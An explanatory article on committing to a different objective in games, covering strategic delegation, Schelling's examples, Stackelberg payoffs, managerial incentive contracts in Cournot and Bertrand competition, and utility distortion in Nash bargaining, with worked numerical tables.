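# Committing to a different objective in games: how an agent can serve its goal by pursuing another one

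## What it means to commit to a different objective

In game theory, a player commits to a different objective when it binds itself to maximise a utility function other than its own and the other players can see that it has done so. The others then expect it to behave differently, and they change their plans. Sometimes the player gains more from these changes, measured by its original utility function, than it loses by no longer maximising that function directly. Economists study the practice as strategic delegation, since one common way to do it is to hand the decision to somebody with different incentives. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), a paper on changes to a game that leave no player worse off, calls it "utility function commitment".

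An agent acting alone gains nothing by committing to a different objective. Someone who wants to stay dry does best by choosing whatever keeps them dry, and no other goal will improve on that, because the rain does not depend on what they want. Any gain has to come from how other players respond to the substitute goal, and describing those responses takes a little game theory.

### Players, utilities and equilibrium

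In a game, each player i has a set of actions and a utility function uᵢ. An outcome consists of one action from every player, and uᵢ assigns each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes that player i prefers.

Multiplying all of a player's utilities by 10, or adding 50 to each, doesn't change how the player ranks outcomes or gambles over outcomes. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) builds this into its definition of a game isomorphism, a relabelling of actions that turns one game into another. Under that definition, each player's utilities may differ between the two games by a positive multiplier and a constant. So a player who adopts 10u + 50 in place of u has the same preferences as before. For the same reason, a score of 7 on one utility function can't be compared with a score of 4 on another.

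One action strictly dominates another if it gives the player more utility whatever the others do. An action is a best response to the others' choices if no other action gives the player more utility against those choices. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Myerson (2009) gives the usual justification for predicting an equilibrium in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, which is that the players could not all believe any other prediction, since at least one of them would then have reason to depart from it.

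That argument rules predictions out without always leaving exactly one. In Myerson's example two people each choose to be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly they get 50 each, and if both are aggressive they get 20 each; a friendly player who meets an aggressive one gets 0 while the other gets 40. Mutual friendliness is an equilibrium, and so is mutual aggression, because neither person gains by being the only one to soften. Saying which equilibrium the players will reach is the problem of equilibrium selection. Moving from 20 each to 50 each would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every player at least as well off. (Some authors require that somebody strictly gain. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, do not, and speak of a strict Pareto improvement when somebody does.)

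### The basic model

The model adds one stage before play, the commitment stage.

1. Each player i fixes an adopted objective vᵢ, which may or may not equal its original objective uᵢ.
2. Every player sees every adopted objective.
3. The players play the game as if the v's were their utilities, and each then judges the outcome by its original u.

A player can send a representative, either a person or a program, to play under an objective it has been given. Let u = (u₁, …, uₙ) be the players' original objectives, and let a(v) be the outcome when they pursue the objectives v = (v₁, …, vₙ) instead. Player i has gained if uᵢ(a(v)) > uᵢ(a(u)). This comparison assumes that a(v) and a(u) are known, which is a safe assumption when each game has a single equilibrium but a real difficulty otherwise.

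The essay *Moral Prisoners* gives a reason to keep scoring by u even though the agent in play now pursues v. It considers agents who are known to act on a function u′ that they have picked to produce the best outcome by u. Such an agent should never use a third function to pick u′. Any function it could end up with that way was already available at the start, so using a third function cannot help, and it might lead the agent to betray its original goal.

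The Temptation Game, a small game from Oesterheld and Conitzer, illustrates the model. The story comes from a larger version in the same paper. Two players each deploy a robot, and the robots share a resource that player 2's robot manages. Player 1's robot can give in to the temptation to steal (T) or refrain (R). Player 2's robot can control access tightly (C) or leave it free (F). The table lists player 1's utility first. The payoffs for (T, C) and (R, F) are from the paper, and those in the other two cells are illustrative.

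| | C | F |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 2 | 6, 0 |
| **R** | 0, 1 | 4, 4 |

T strictly dominates R for player 1, who gets 1 instead of 0 if player 2 plays C, and 6 instead of 4 if player 2 plays F. Player 2 can work this out and plays C, because against T it gets 2 from C and 0 from F. The outcome is (T, C), and player 1 gets 1. Both players prefer (R, F), but player 1 cannot get there by promising to refrain, because once player 2 leaves access free, player 1 gets 6 by stealing and only 4 by refraining.

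Now let player 1 adopt v₁, which equals u₁ plus 3 whenever player 1 plays R. Player 2 keeps its original objective. The representatives face this game:

| | C | F |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 2 | 6, 0 |
| **R** | 3, 1 | 7, 4 |

R now dominates, since 3 is greater than 1 and 7 is greater than 6. Player 2 sees this and plays F, its best response to R. The outcome (R, F) is worth 4 to player 1 by u₁, so player 1 gains 3, from 1 to 4. The 7 in the second table is the outcome's value by v₁ and is not part of the gain, because player 1 could have adopted 100v₁ instead, which would have made the entry 700 without changing how either player acts.

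Any bonus above 2 makes R dominant, because T beats R by 1 against C and by 2 against F. A bonus below 1 leaves T dominant. The bonus must apply to R alone, because adding 3 to all four cells would just shift the payoffs. Subtracting 3 from both T cells is the same change of objective as adding 3 to both R cells, so one can think of v₁ as either a taste for refraining or a fine for theft.

### Schelling's account

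The idea entered the literature through the example of a fine, in Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling asked how a buyer could persuade a seller that he will pay no more than $16,000 for a house, when the seller knows it is worth $20,000 to him. It is easier to convince people of true things than of false ones, so Schelling's advice was to make it true. If the house is valuable because it is near the buyer's business, he could move the business, but then the house really would be worth less to him and he would be no better off than if he had paid the higher price. He could instead make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then leave him $2,000 worse off than not buying, and any higher price would be worse still. A seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale. In Schelling's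 words, the buyer's "true incentive" has changed. If the seller accepts, the buyer never pays the forfeit, and he gains $4,000 by his original objective.

Player 2 gained from the commitment in the robot game, but the seller here loses from it. The basic model does not determine whether a player gains or loses from such a commitment.

Schelling later described making a commitment, threat or promise as reducing some of one's own payoffs selectively, visibly and irreversibly. In a game with finitely many outcomes, such reductions can create the same incentives as adopting any other objective. Subtracting a large enough constant from any objective v puts it at or below u at every outcome, and the difference is a schedule of penalties, one for each outcome. A player who commits through real penalties suffers a loss, measured by u, if play ends on a penalised outcome, whereas a player who can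 simply change what its representative wants suffers no such loss. In the robot game the two methods give the same result, because the fine falls only on T and nobody plays T.

A penalty can also be too small. In one of Schelling's matrices, a commitment succeeds only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds 2. Otherwise, the other side can see that the player will break it anyway, and the penalty only reduces the player's payoff.

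He also gives a version without a penalty, which is closer to the modern model. Column chooses I or II, and Row sees that choice before picking i or ii. Each cell lists Row's payoff, then Column's, then (in brackets) what a third party receives.

| | I | II |
|---|---|---|
| **i** | 5, 3 (2) | 0, 2 (1) |
| **ii** | 0, 4 (1) | 1, 5 (0) |

If Row plays for itself, it will answer I with i and II with ii. Column foresees this and chooses II, which gives Column 5 and Row 1. Now suppose Row irrevocably hands its move to the third party, who does better with i whatever Column chooses: 2 rather than 1 after I, and 1 rather than 0 after II. Column now gets 3 from I and 2 from II, so it picks I, and Row gets 5. Even if Row has to provide the third party's payoff of 2 from its own, it keeps 3, compared with the 1 it gets by playing for itself.

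The power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that this idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* rather than the book itself. Myerson notes that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who did much to build the modern theory of noncooperative games, credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether a player can make firm commitments. The idea has since been applied to machines. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) quotes Omohundro's 2008 observation that an artificial agent might get a better outcome by changing its utility function and then revealing the change to an opponent. The paper presents this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence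 can be combined with any final goal, because a more intelligent agent would be more likely to make such a change.

### Actions, pretences and tastes

Committing to an objective can look like committing to an action, and in the robot game the two are the same in practice. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that in their version, player 1 could simply order its representative to play R. Schelling described both kinds of commitment for bargaining agents. A principal can give the agent instructions that are hard to change, or use an agent with "an incentive structure of his own". His example of the second is the motor insurer, which can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private driver can because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents.

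Committing to an objective differs from committing to an action when the player wants to bind one part of its behaviour and leave the rest to judgement. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Complicated Temptation Game, the robots must also choose between two projects. They work better on the same project, but player 1 prefers the first and player 2 the second, and dominance does not determine the choice. If player 1 commits to the action "refrain, and work on project 1", it renounces theft but also claims its preferred project, and player 2 may respond with hostility. Player 1 can instead restrict its representative to refraining and give it a utility of 4 if both robots work on the first project, 2 if both work on the second and 1 if they split up. The representatives then settle the choice of project as best they can.

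Pretending to have an objective is different from committing to it, and the first payoff table above shows why player 1 would be tempted to pretend. If player 2 wrongly believes that player 1 has adopted v₁, player 2 plays F, player 1 steals, and player 1 gets 6 instead of the 4 that an honest commitment would bring. But player 2 knows these payoffs too, so a bare announcement should not change its choice of C, and the outcome should remain (T, C).

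A sincere change that nobody can see does worse than no change at all. Player 1 refrains, player 2 goes on controlling access because it expects theft, and player 1 gets 0. *Moral Prisoners* describes the same trouble in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Two prisoners may each have come to dislike being the only one to defect, and each may still defect, sure that the other has had no such change of heart. So the second step of the model is doing a lot of work. (Whether the commitment survives when the other side sees it only imperfectly is a separate and harder question.)

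Finally, some players simply care about others or about fairness, and by the usual convention u already includes that concern. *A solution concept for games with altruism and cooperation* (2013) explains that von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed a player's utility function holds everything relevant to its preferences. The paper argues that this asks too much of real people, who often violate expected utility theory, but the convention is useful here because it separates what a player cares about from an objective she commits to. An open textbook, *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015), describes a case in which the rules and possible outcomes stay fixed while the first player's ranking of the outcomes varies. With one ranking it is rational for her to choose Steal, and with another it is rational to choose Split. These are different games because she wants different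 things, and neither involves a commitment.

Suppose player 1 in the robot game had always disliked theft enough to lower its payoff from stealing by 3 units. Its original objective would be v₁, (R, F) really would be worth 7 to it, and it would have gained nothing from commitment because it had made none. An observer who saw only the play could not tell this player from one that had adopted v₁ for advantage. This player's success is measured by v₁, whereas the other's is still measured by the objective it had before adopting v₁.

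This affects how one reads results about games between people with such concerns. In *Games of Love and Hate*, Ray and Vohra (2018) study players whose payoffs depend on their own actions and, positively or negatively, on the other players' payoffs. They prove that if these interdependent payoffs have a single bounded solution for every combination of actions, every Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. The theorem is reassuring about the welfare of players who really love and hate each other, but if they had only adopted love and hate as objectives, it would guarantee efficiency as measured by the v's, and the outcome could still be bad for everyone as measured by the u's.

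## Choosing a new objective when only one player commits

In the robot game, player 1 gained 3 by adopting a bonus for refraining, but a different objective might have gained it more. Suppose that player 2 keeps its original objective u₂ and that player 1 can adopt any v₁. To find the best v₁, player 1 can work out what it would do if it moved first and player 2 could see its move, and then look for an objective under which its representative would do the same.

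### The Stackelberg payoff

Economists call a player who moves first in this way a Stackelberg leader. Player 1's Stackelberg payoff S₁ is the most it can get by committing to a strategy, given that player 2 sees the commitment and responds as well as it can:

S₁ = max u₁(s₁, s₂), over all strategies s₁ and all s₂ that are best responses to s₁ by u₂.

If player 2 has several equally good responses, the definition uses the one that is best for player 1.

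In the robot game, player 1's best fixed action is to refrain (R), which gives it a payoff of 4 instead of the 1 it gets by stealing (T). Player 1 can commit to any fixed action by giving its representative an objective v₁ that equals 1 if player 1 takes that action and 0 otherwise. The representative then takes the action whatever it expects from player 2, and player 2 responds to that action.

No adopted objective v₁ can bring player 1 more than S₁. In any Nash equilibrium (s₁, s₂) of the game with utilities v₁ and u₂, s₂ is a best response to s₁ under u₂. S₁ is the maximum of u₁ over all pairs with this property, so u₁(s₁, s₂) ≤ S₁.

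In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, a player who moves first gets no more than the equilibrium payoff, so no change of objective helps.

The proof assumes that player 2 still judges outcomes by u₂. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) drops that assumption by letting the leader also promise payments that depend on the outcome. In one of the paper's games, the leader gets 0 in the only equilibrium, and neither committing to a strategy nor promising payments gets her more by itself. If she commits to playing her two actions with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and promises the follower 1 unit at one particular outcome, the follower becomes willing to take the action the leader prefers, and the leader gets 1/3 on average.

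With two players, a computer can find the best such commitment quickly. For each of the follower's actions, it finds the leader's best way to induce that action, then compares the results. The same search without the payments finds S₁. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that with three players, the problem with payments is NP-hard even if the leader has only one action, which means that no efficient method for it is known.

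### When the best strategy is a mixture

Player 1 can get more than 4 in the robot game if it can commit to randomizing between stealing and refraining. Suppose it refrains with probability r. Player 2 gets 2 − r from controlling access (C) and 4r from leaving it free (F), so F is a best response once r reaches 2/5. At r = 2/5, player 1 steals as often as it can without making player 2 switch to C, and gets 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2.

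This is hard to achieve through an objective. A representative that maximises expected v₁ will mix two actions only if it is indifferent between them, in which case every other mixture is equally good by v₁. A bonus of exactly 2 for refraining makes T and R both worth 6 against F. Refraining with probability 2/5 is then part of an equilibrium, but so is refraining with any higher probability, and player 1's payoff by u₁ could be anything from 4 to 5.2. An objective that is 0 at every outcome would be worse, since it also allows the original outcome (T, C), which is worth 1 by u₁.

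A bonus slightly below 2 avoids this problem. For any bonus b between 1 and 2, the representative prefers R if player 2 plays C, and T if player 2 plays F. The only equilibrium is then mixed. The representative refrains with probability 2/5, which makes player 2 indifferent, and player 2 plays F with probability b − 1, which makes the representative indifferent. Player 1's expected u₁ is 0.6 + 4.6(b − 1), which is 2.9 when b is 1.5, 4.74 when b is 1.9, and approaches 5.2 as b approaches 2.

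Player 2 gets only 1.6 in these equilibria, compared with 2 before any commitment and 4 when the bonus was 3. The calculation assumes that Player 2 plays a best response, but a real opponent might respond to such a commitment with hostility instead.

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) applies the same device to repeated games that people let learning programs play for them, as advertisers do when software bids on their behalf. Each user tells the program what the outcomes are worth, so a user who misreports these values in effect gives the program an adopted objective. The program adjusts its play until, over the long run, no single fixed action would have done noticeably better. If the game with the reported payoffs has a unique equilibrium of the kind such programs approach, their average play converges to it.

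In Kolumbus and Nisan's first example, the row player has a dominant action and gets 2 if both users are truthful. If she reports one of her payoffs as 5 when it is really 1, the programs approach a mixed equilibrium where her true payoff is 3, and larger exaggerations bring it towards 3.5. Kolumbus and Nisan also prove a general result for two-player games in which repeatedly deleting strictly dominated actions leaves a single outcome. In these games, a player can gain by misreporting if its Stackelberg payoff is higher than its payoff at that outcome and the range of possible reports is wide enough.

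They also give a variant of matching pennies in which committing to a fixed action would not help the row player. She wants to match the column player's choice and gets 2 for matching on the first action and 1 for matching on the second. If she committed to either action, the column player would avoid it and she would get −1. With truthful reports she gets 1/5, but if she reports the 2 as a 1, she gets 1/3. Her own program still plays the first action two thirds of the time, because that proportion depends only on the column player's payoffs. But her misreport makes the column player's program play its first action, the one she wants, half the time instead of two fifths of the time.

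### Paying a manager to sell too much

Scrimitore traces the economic literature on using managers' contracts in this way back to Vickers in 1985. In the standard example, two firms sell the same product and choose their quantities, q₁ and q₂, at the same time. Suppose the price is 15 − q₁ − q₂ and each unit costs 3 to make. Firm 1's profit is then q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), and its best response to q₂ is (12 − q₂)/2. If both firms maximise profit, each makes 4 units, the price is 7, and each earns 16.

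Now suppose firm 1's owner, who still cares only about profit, hires a manager and pays him to maximise revenue. The manager ignores the unit cost, so his best response is (15 − q₂)/2. Firm 2 still produces (12 − q₁)/2. Solving the two equations gives q₁ = 6 and q₂ = 3. The price falls to 6, and firm 1 earns 18 while firm 2 earns 9.

This is firm 1's Stackelberg payoff. If firm 1 could commit to a quantity q₁, it would expect firm 2 to produce (12 − q₁)/2, leaving firm 1 a profit of q₁(12 − q₁)/2. That profit is highest at q₁ = 6, where it equals 18. The owner has reached this upper bound without specifying a quantity.

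Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, consider the wider family of objectives α × profit + (1 − α) × revenue. A manager with this objective behaves as if each unit cost 3α. In the example, he produces 6 − 2α, firm 2 produces 3 + α, and the owner of firm 1 earns 18 − 2α².

| Weight on profit, α | q₁ | q₂ | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (profit only) | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
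| 0.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 12.25 |
| 0 (revenue only) | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| −1 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 |

In the last row, the manager's pay falls as profit rises, and he oversells so much that the owner's profit falls back to 16. Revenue maximisation is the best objective here only because of the numbers chosen. If each unit cost 5, a revenue-maximising manager would earn the owner about 11.1, the same as a profit-maximising one, and the best weight would be 0.5, earning the owner 12.5.

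Kolumbus and Nisan find the same effect when a user understates her costs to her own program. In their market, her true unit cost is 1/2, and reporting 3/8 raises her profit from 1/36 to 1/32, the same one-eighth increase as from 16 to 18. All these gains require the other side to keep its original objective. If firm 2's owner also hires an aggressive manager, both owners can end up worse off.

A firm that already moves first gains nothing from a contract that distorts its manager's incentives. In *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011), firms choose their quantities in turn, and only the first firm's owners do not use such a contract.

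A mistaken belief can sometimes have the same effect as an adopted objective. In *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (2019), Heller and Winter study players who respond optimally to distorted beliefs about what the other will do. If firm 1 maximised profit but stubbornly believed that firm 2 would produce nothing, it would make 12/2 = 6 units, and firm 2, seeing this, would make 3. But no belief can make a strictly dominated action optimal, so beliefs can't replace the adopted objective in the robot game, where refraining is dominated.

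### Why not simply order six units?

The owner of firm 1 could have told the manager to make 6 units and earned the same profit of 18. Fershtman and Judd point out that if the owner knows the state of the market, a contract that fixes the quantity can reach the same points on the rival's response curve as a contract that pays for profit and revenue. They need uncertainty to explain why an owner would use incentives instead of fixing the quantity.

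To see the difference, suppose the number 15 in the price formula is only an average. Demand is either weak, with a price of 12 − q₁ − q₂, or strong, with a price of 18 − q₁ − q₂, and the two are equally likely. The owner has to commit before learning which it is, but the manager and firm 2 both know when they choose.

If the owner fixes the quantity, 6 is still the best choice. It earns 9 when demand is weak and 27 when it is strong, averaging 18. A revenue-maximising manager makes 5 units when demand is weak and 7 when it is strong, earning 10 and 28, an average of 19. A profit-maximising manager would average 17, and an owner who could specify the ideal quantity for each state would average 19.125, so having the manager maximise revenue captures nearly all of the available gain.

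An objective is therefore the better commitment when the principal can't foresee the situation the representative will face, or can foresee it but can't work out the right move. The owner in this example doesn't need a list of market conditions or a table of quantities, but she does need to know roughly how firm 2 will respond in order to decide which way to distort the objective and how far. Kolumbus and Nisan make the same point about their users, who leave the moves to their programs but still have to anticipate how the programs will affect each other.

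Some kinds of uncertainty make the objective less useful. When the firms' costs are uncertain, Fershtman and Judd find that owners move back towards plain profit maximisation as costs become more variable, because they have to use the same weight α for every cost the manager may face. A fixed quantity also has an advantage when the other side can commit as well. The rival can influence a manager with an objective, because he reacts to what the rival does, but it can't influence one with a fixed quota.

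### Why a small change usually helps

The owner can gain without finding the ideal contract. Suppose the manager produces 4 + d units, where d is small. If firm 2 kept producing 4, firm 1's profit would be (4 + d)(4 − d) = 16 − d², so with d = 0.1 the owner would lose only 0.01. But firm 2 responds by cutting its output by d/2, so firm 1's profit is (4 + d)(4 − d/2) = 16 + 2d − d²/2. With d = 0.1 the owner gains 0.195.

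The general argument is short. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two players' actions, and let b(x₁) be player 2's best response to x₁. As x₁ increases and player 2 responds, player 1's original utility changes at the rate

∂u₁/∂x₁ + (∂u₁/∂x₂) × b′(x₁).

At an equilibrium of the original game, x₁ is already a best response under u₁, so the first term is zero. Player 1's direct loss is therefore second-order, meaning that it shrinks with the square of the change. The second term is the effect of player 2's reaction, which shrinks only in proportion to the change. Unless this term is zero, a small enough move in one direction or the other leaves player 1 better off.

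*What to Maximize If You Must*, an economics paper about the evolution of preferences, contains a very general version of this result. In almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's payoffs, some amount of the distortion benefits the player by changing how opponents play.

The calculus requires that actions can vary continuously and that the equilibrium is not at the edge of the possible range. With only a few possible actions, a small change of objective may have no effect, as with a bonus below 1 in the robot game.

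### Tougher or softer

The sign of the second term shows whether player 1 gains by raising or lowering its action. In the quantity example, firm 2's output hurts firm 1, so ∂u₁/∂x₂ is negative. Firm 2 produces less when firm 1 produces more, so b′ is also negative. Their product is positive, so firm 1 gains by producing more. Economists call these quantities strategic substitutes because each firm wants to produce less when the other produces more.

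The result is usually reversed when firms choose prices. Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products, and each sells 45 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price) units, at a cost of 3 per unit. Both terms are positive because a higher price at firm 2 helps firm 1, and firm 2 will charge more if firm 1 does, which makes the prices strategic complements. Firm 1 again gains by raising x₁, but x₁ is now its price, and a higher price is the softer choice.

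If both firms maximise profit, each charges 17 and earns 392. Firm 1's best commitment is a price of 18, which its owner can achieve by giving the manager an objective under which each unit seems to cost 4.875. Firm 2 then charges 17.25. Firm 1's profit rises to 393.75, but firm 2's rises to about 406.1, because firm 2 benefits from firm 1's higher price while raising its own by less. In Fershtman and Judd's terms, the owner gives profit a weight above 1 and penalises the manager for sales.

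*The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy*, a set of teaching notes, gives economists' nicknames for these commitments. A "top dog" commits to being tough and a "fat cat" commits to being soft, in both cases so that rivals will be soft. According to the notes, a firm should avoid a commitment that would make it soft and its rivals tough.

The rule holds only if the commitment has no direct effect on the rival's response function, an assumption that von Ungern-Sternberg makes explicit for investments such as advertising and research in *A Note on Fat Cats and Puppy Dogs*. Advertising can violate this assumption, because it may change demand for the rival's product whatever quantities the firms then choose. A pure change of objective satisfies it, since u₂ depends on what player 1 does and not on what player 1's representative is maximising. An owner who changes her manager's incentives in a way that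 also alters the market has to account for both effects.

### Distorting a utility function in bargaining

In the examples so far, player 1 gains because player 2 chooses a different action. In bargaining, player 1 can instead gain through the rule that divides the goods. The Nash bargaining solution, proposed by John Nash in 1950, selects the agreement that maximises the product of the players' utility gains compared with having no agreement.

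Suppose two players divide one unit of a good, and each gets 0 if they fail to agree. Player 1 receives x and values it at √x, while player 2 values its share at 1 − x. The solution maximises the product of these utilities, √x(1 − x). Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − x = 2x, so player 1 gets 1/3. If the rule treated player 1's utility as x, the product would be x(1 − x) and player 1 would get 1/2. Player 1's payoff under its original objective rises from √(1/3), about 0.58, to √(1/2), about 0.71.

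The functions √x and x rank definite amounts in the same order and differ only over gambles. A player with utility √x is risk-averse, so it prefers half the good for certain to an even chance of getting all of it, while a player with utility x is indifferent between the two. The risk-averse player fares worse because its utility rises quickly for the first small share and slowly after that, so the product of the two players' utilities is largest when most of the good goes to the other side. It can avoid this by sending a risk-neutral representative to bargain for it.

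The rule determines the outcome here, not player 2's best response, so the Stackelberg bound does not limit the gain, and the limit has to come from the objectives that player 1 may adopt. If the rule considers only definite divisions, a player with the objective xᵏ gets k/(k + 1), which approaches the whole unit as k grows. The literature usually requires utility functions to be concave, which Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, interprets to mean that everybody knows the players are risk-averse. Under that restriction k can't exceed 1, and player 1 can get at most half the good against a linear opponent.

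In *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, Crawford and Varian (1979) studied what happens when players can declare any concave utility function. According to Kıbrıs, they found that each player's dominant strategy is to declare the least concave function that fits its ranking of the outcomes. With a single good, that function is linear and the players divide the good equally.

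With several goods, a player can also misstate which combinations it prefers, and Kıbrıs notes that players then no longer have dominant strategies. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, analysed this case for a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's. He considered the allocations that two people with equal incomes could reach by trading at market prices, given a limited amount of each good. Every such allocation, calculated from the players' true utilities, is a Nash equilibrium outcome of the game in which they declare false ones. Kıbrıs cautions that other outcomes of such games can be inefficient, meaning that a different division would have been better for both players by their true utilities.

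## What happens when every player chooses a new objective

Firm 1's owner raised her profit from 16 to 18 by paying her manager for revenue, but only because firm 2 kept maximising profit. Firm 2's owner can do the same. If both owners can choose their managers' objectives, the commitment stage becomes a game in which each owner chooses a contract, and the best choice depends on the other owner's contract.

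Vickers analysed this game in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), as did Fershtman and Judd (1987) and Sklivas in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987). The models are so similar that later writers usually treat them as one. Owners who care only about profit simultaneously choose how to pay their managers, typically based on a mix of profit and sales. The managers see both contracts and then compete.

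### Solving the quantity game backwards

We solve a game like this backward, first working out what the managers would do under every pair of contracts, then looking for a pair that neither owner wants to change. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means the managers would play an equilibrium after any pair of contracts, including pairs the owners don't choose.

In the quantity example, the price was 15 − q₁ − q₂, and a manager with weight α on profit acted as if each unit cost 3α instead of 3. When both managers have such contracts, their best responses meet at

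q₁ = 5 − 2α₁ + α₂ and q₂ = 5 − 2α₂ + α₁.

The price is then 5 + α₁ + α₂, and firm 1's profit is (2 + α₁ + α₂)(5 − 2α₁ + α₂). Owner 1 can't change α₂, so she maximises this profit by choosing α₁ = (1 − α₂)/4. If owner 2 pays for profit alone, α₂ is 1 and owner 1's best weight is 0, as before. If owner 2 follows the same rule, both weights are 0.2.

In equilibrium, each owner puts a weight of 0.2 on profit and 0.8 on revenue. Each firm makes 4.8 units instead of 4, the price falls from 7 to 5.4, and each firm's profit falls from 16 to 11.52.

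The table shows what happens if each owner chooses between this contract and one that pays for profit alone. Firm 1's profit is listed first.

| | Firm 2 pays for profit | Firm 2 uses weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 pays for profit** | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| **Firm 1 uses weight 0.2** | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each owner earns more with the aggressive contract whatever the other owner does, yet both would earn more if neither used it. Fershtman and Judd call this "dual leadership", because each owner acts as a Stackelberg leader towards the other firm's manager. Each owner's contract does make the rival's manager produce less than he otherwise would, but because he also has an aggressive contract, he still produces more than he did when everybody maximised profit.

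The owners lose, but their customers gain from the lower price. Fershtman and Judd find that the contracts also improve efficiency when costs differ, because they shift production towards the lower-cost firm. If firm 1's unit cost were 2 and firm 2's were 3, firm 1 would make 56% of the output with profit-maximising managers and 60% with equilibrium contracts. Firm 1's owner would put a weight of −0.5 on profit, so her manager's pay would fall as profit rose.

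The distortion depends on having a few rivals to influence. A monopolist has none, so she wants her manager to maximise profit. Fershtman and Judd prove that the weight on profit approaches 1 as the number of firms grows. In the example, the weight is 0.2 for two or three firms, about 0.64 for ten and about 0.96 for a hundred.

Governments can also take the owners' role. Fershtman and Judd compare their model with Brander and Spencer's work on trade, in which a government changes the incentives of its country's firms so that foreign firms respond favourably.

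### A way out that uncertainty closes

If an owner caught in this dilemma returned to a profit-maximising manager, she would earn 10.24 rather than recover the profit of 16. She could do better by ordering her manager to make exactly 4 units. Firm 2's owner could then no longer influence that manager's output, and 4 units would be the best choice for firm 2 as well. Fershtman and Judd point out that if owners can use such quotas and know the state of the market, the original outcome is an equilibrium again.

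The aggressive contracts are also still an equilibrium. If owner 1 uses the weight 0.2, owner 2's best quantity is 4.8 units, and she earns the same whether she orders that quantity directly or writes the contract that leads to it. Fershtman and Judd expect owners in this position to choose the quotas, because both firms earn more with them.

Quotas are less attractive when demand is uncertain, as the example with weak and strong demand showed. An owner could tell her manager to maximise profit instead, but then the other owner could influence him again. So the prediction that both firms will oversell depends partly on the owners' need for flexible managers.

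### When firms compete on price

Now suppose the firms choose prices and production costs nothing. Each firm sells 12 − 2pᵢ + pⱼ units, where pᵢ is its own price and pⱼ is its rival's. A profit-maximising firm's best response is to charge (12 + pⱼ)/4, so when both maximise profit, each charges 4, sells 8 units and earns 32.

With no costs, profit and revenue are the same, so a contract that mixes them has no effect. Each owner can instead charge her manager a fee t for every unit he sells, so that he maximises profit minus t times the number of units he sells. The fee raises the manager's price by t/2 for any price the rival sets.

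Solving backwards gives t = 6/11 for both owners. The price rises from 4 to about 4.36, each firm sells about 7.64 units, and its profit rises from 32 to about 33.3.

| | Firm 2 charges no fee | Firm 2 charges 6/11 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 charges no fee** | 32, 32 | 33.17, 32.14 |
| **Firm 1 charges 6/11** | 32.14, 33.17 | 33.32, 33.32 |

Each owner again has a reason to commit whether or not the other does, but now both are better off when both commit, and their customers pay more. An owner's profit rises by only about 0.15 from her own fee and by nearly 1.2 from the other owner's. The firms' prices are still far from 6, the price that would be best for them jointly and would earn each of them 36. By committing separately, they get about a third of the possible gain.

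This agrees with Sklivas's conclusion that delegation moves firms that compete on quantity towards perfect competition, and firms that compete on price towards collusion.

### Why the two cases differ

Whether firms compete on quantity or price, each owner wants the rival's manager to hold back, by producing less or charging more. When quantities are strategic substitutes, an owner achieves this by making her own manager aggressive, but if both owners do so, neither manager holds back. When prices are strategic complements, each owner instead makes her own manager hold back, which is also what the other owner wants.

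The two owners can also give their managers opposite incentives. Fershtman and Judd consider a market where one firm sets its price and the other sets its quantity. The price-setter's owner would pay her manager to oversell, so that the other firm cuts its output, while the quantity-setter's owner might pay her manager to keep output low and prices high.

The direction of the change depends on how the firms compete as well as on the products they sell. Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, compare price and quantity competition using a single pair of demand curves. Each owner (or "principal") can make her manager put positive or negative weight on the rival's profit, in addition to caring about her own. Without such contracts, each firm earns 44.4 if they compete on price and 73.5 if they compete on quantity. With the equilibrium contracts, each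 earns 67.2 in both cases, from 5.6 units sold at a price of 12. Delegation therefore softens price competition and sharpens quantity competition. Potters and Yang took the procedure for pairing the two games from Miller and Pazgal's *The Equivalence of Price and Quantity Competition with Delegation* (2001).

### When owners can write any contract

The results so far depend on simple contracts, which reward profit, sales or the rival's profit at a constant rate. Fershtman and Judd adopted that restriction partly to keep the problem solvable. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) obtained a much broader result in *Observable Contracts*. If the players act through agents and the contracts are common knowledge (everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on), every Pareto-optimal outcome of the original game can become the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with agents.

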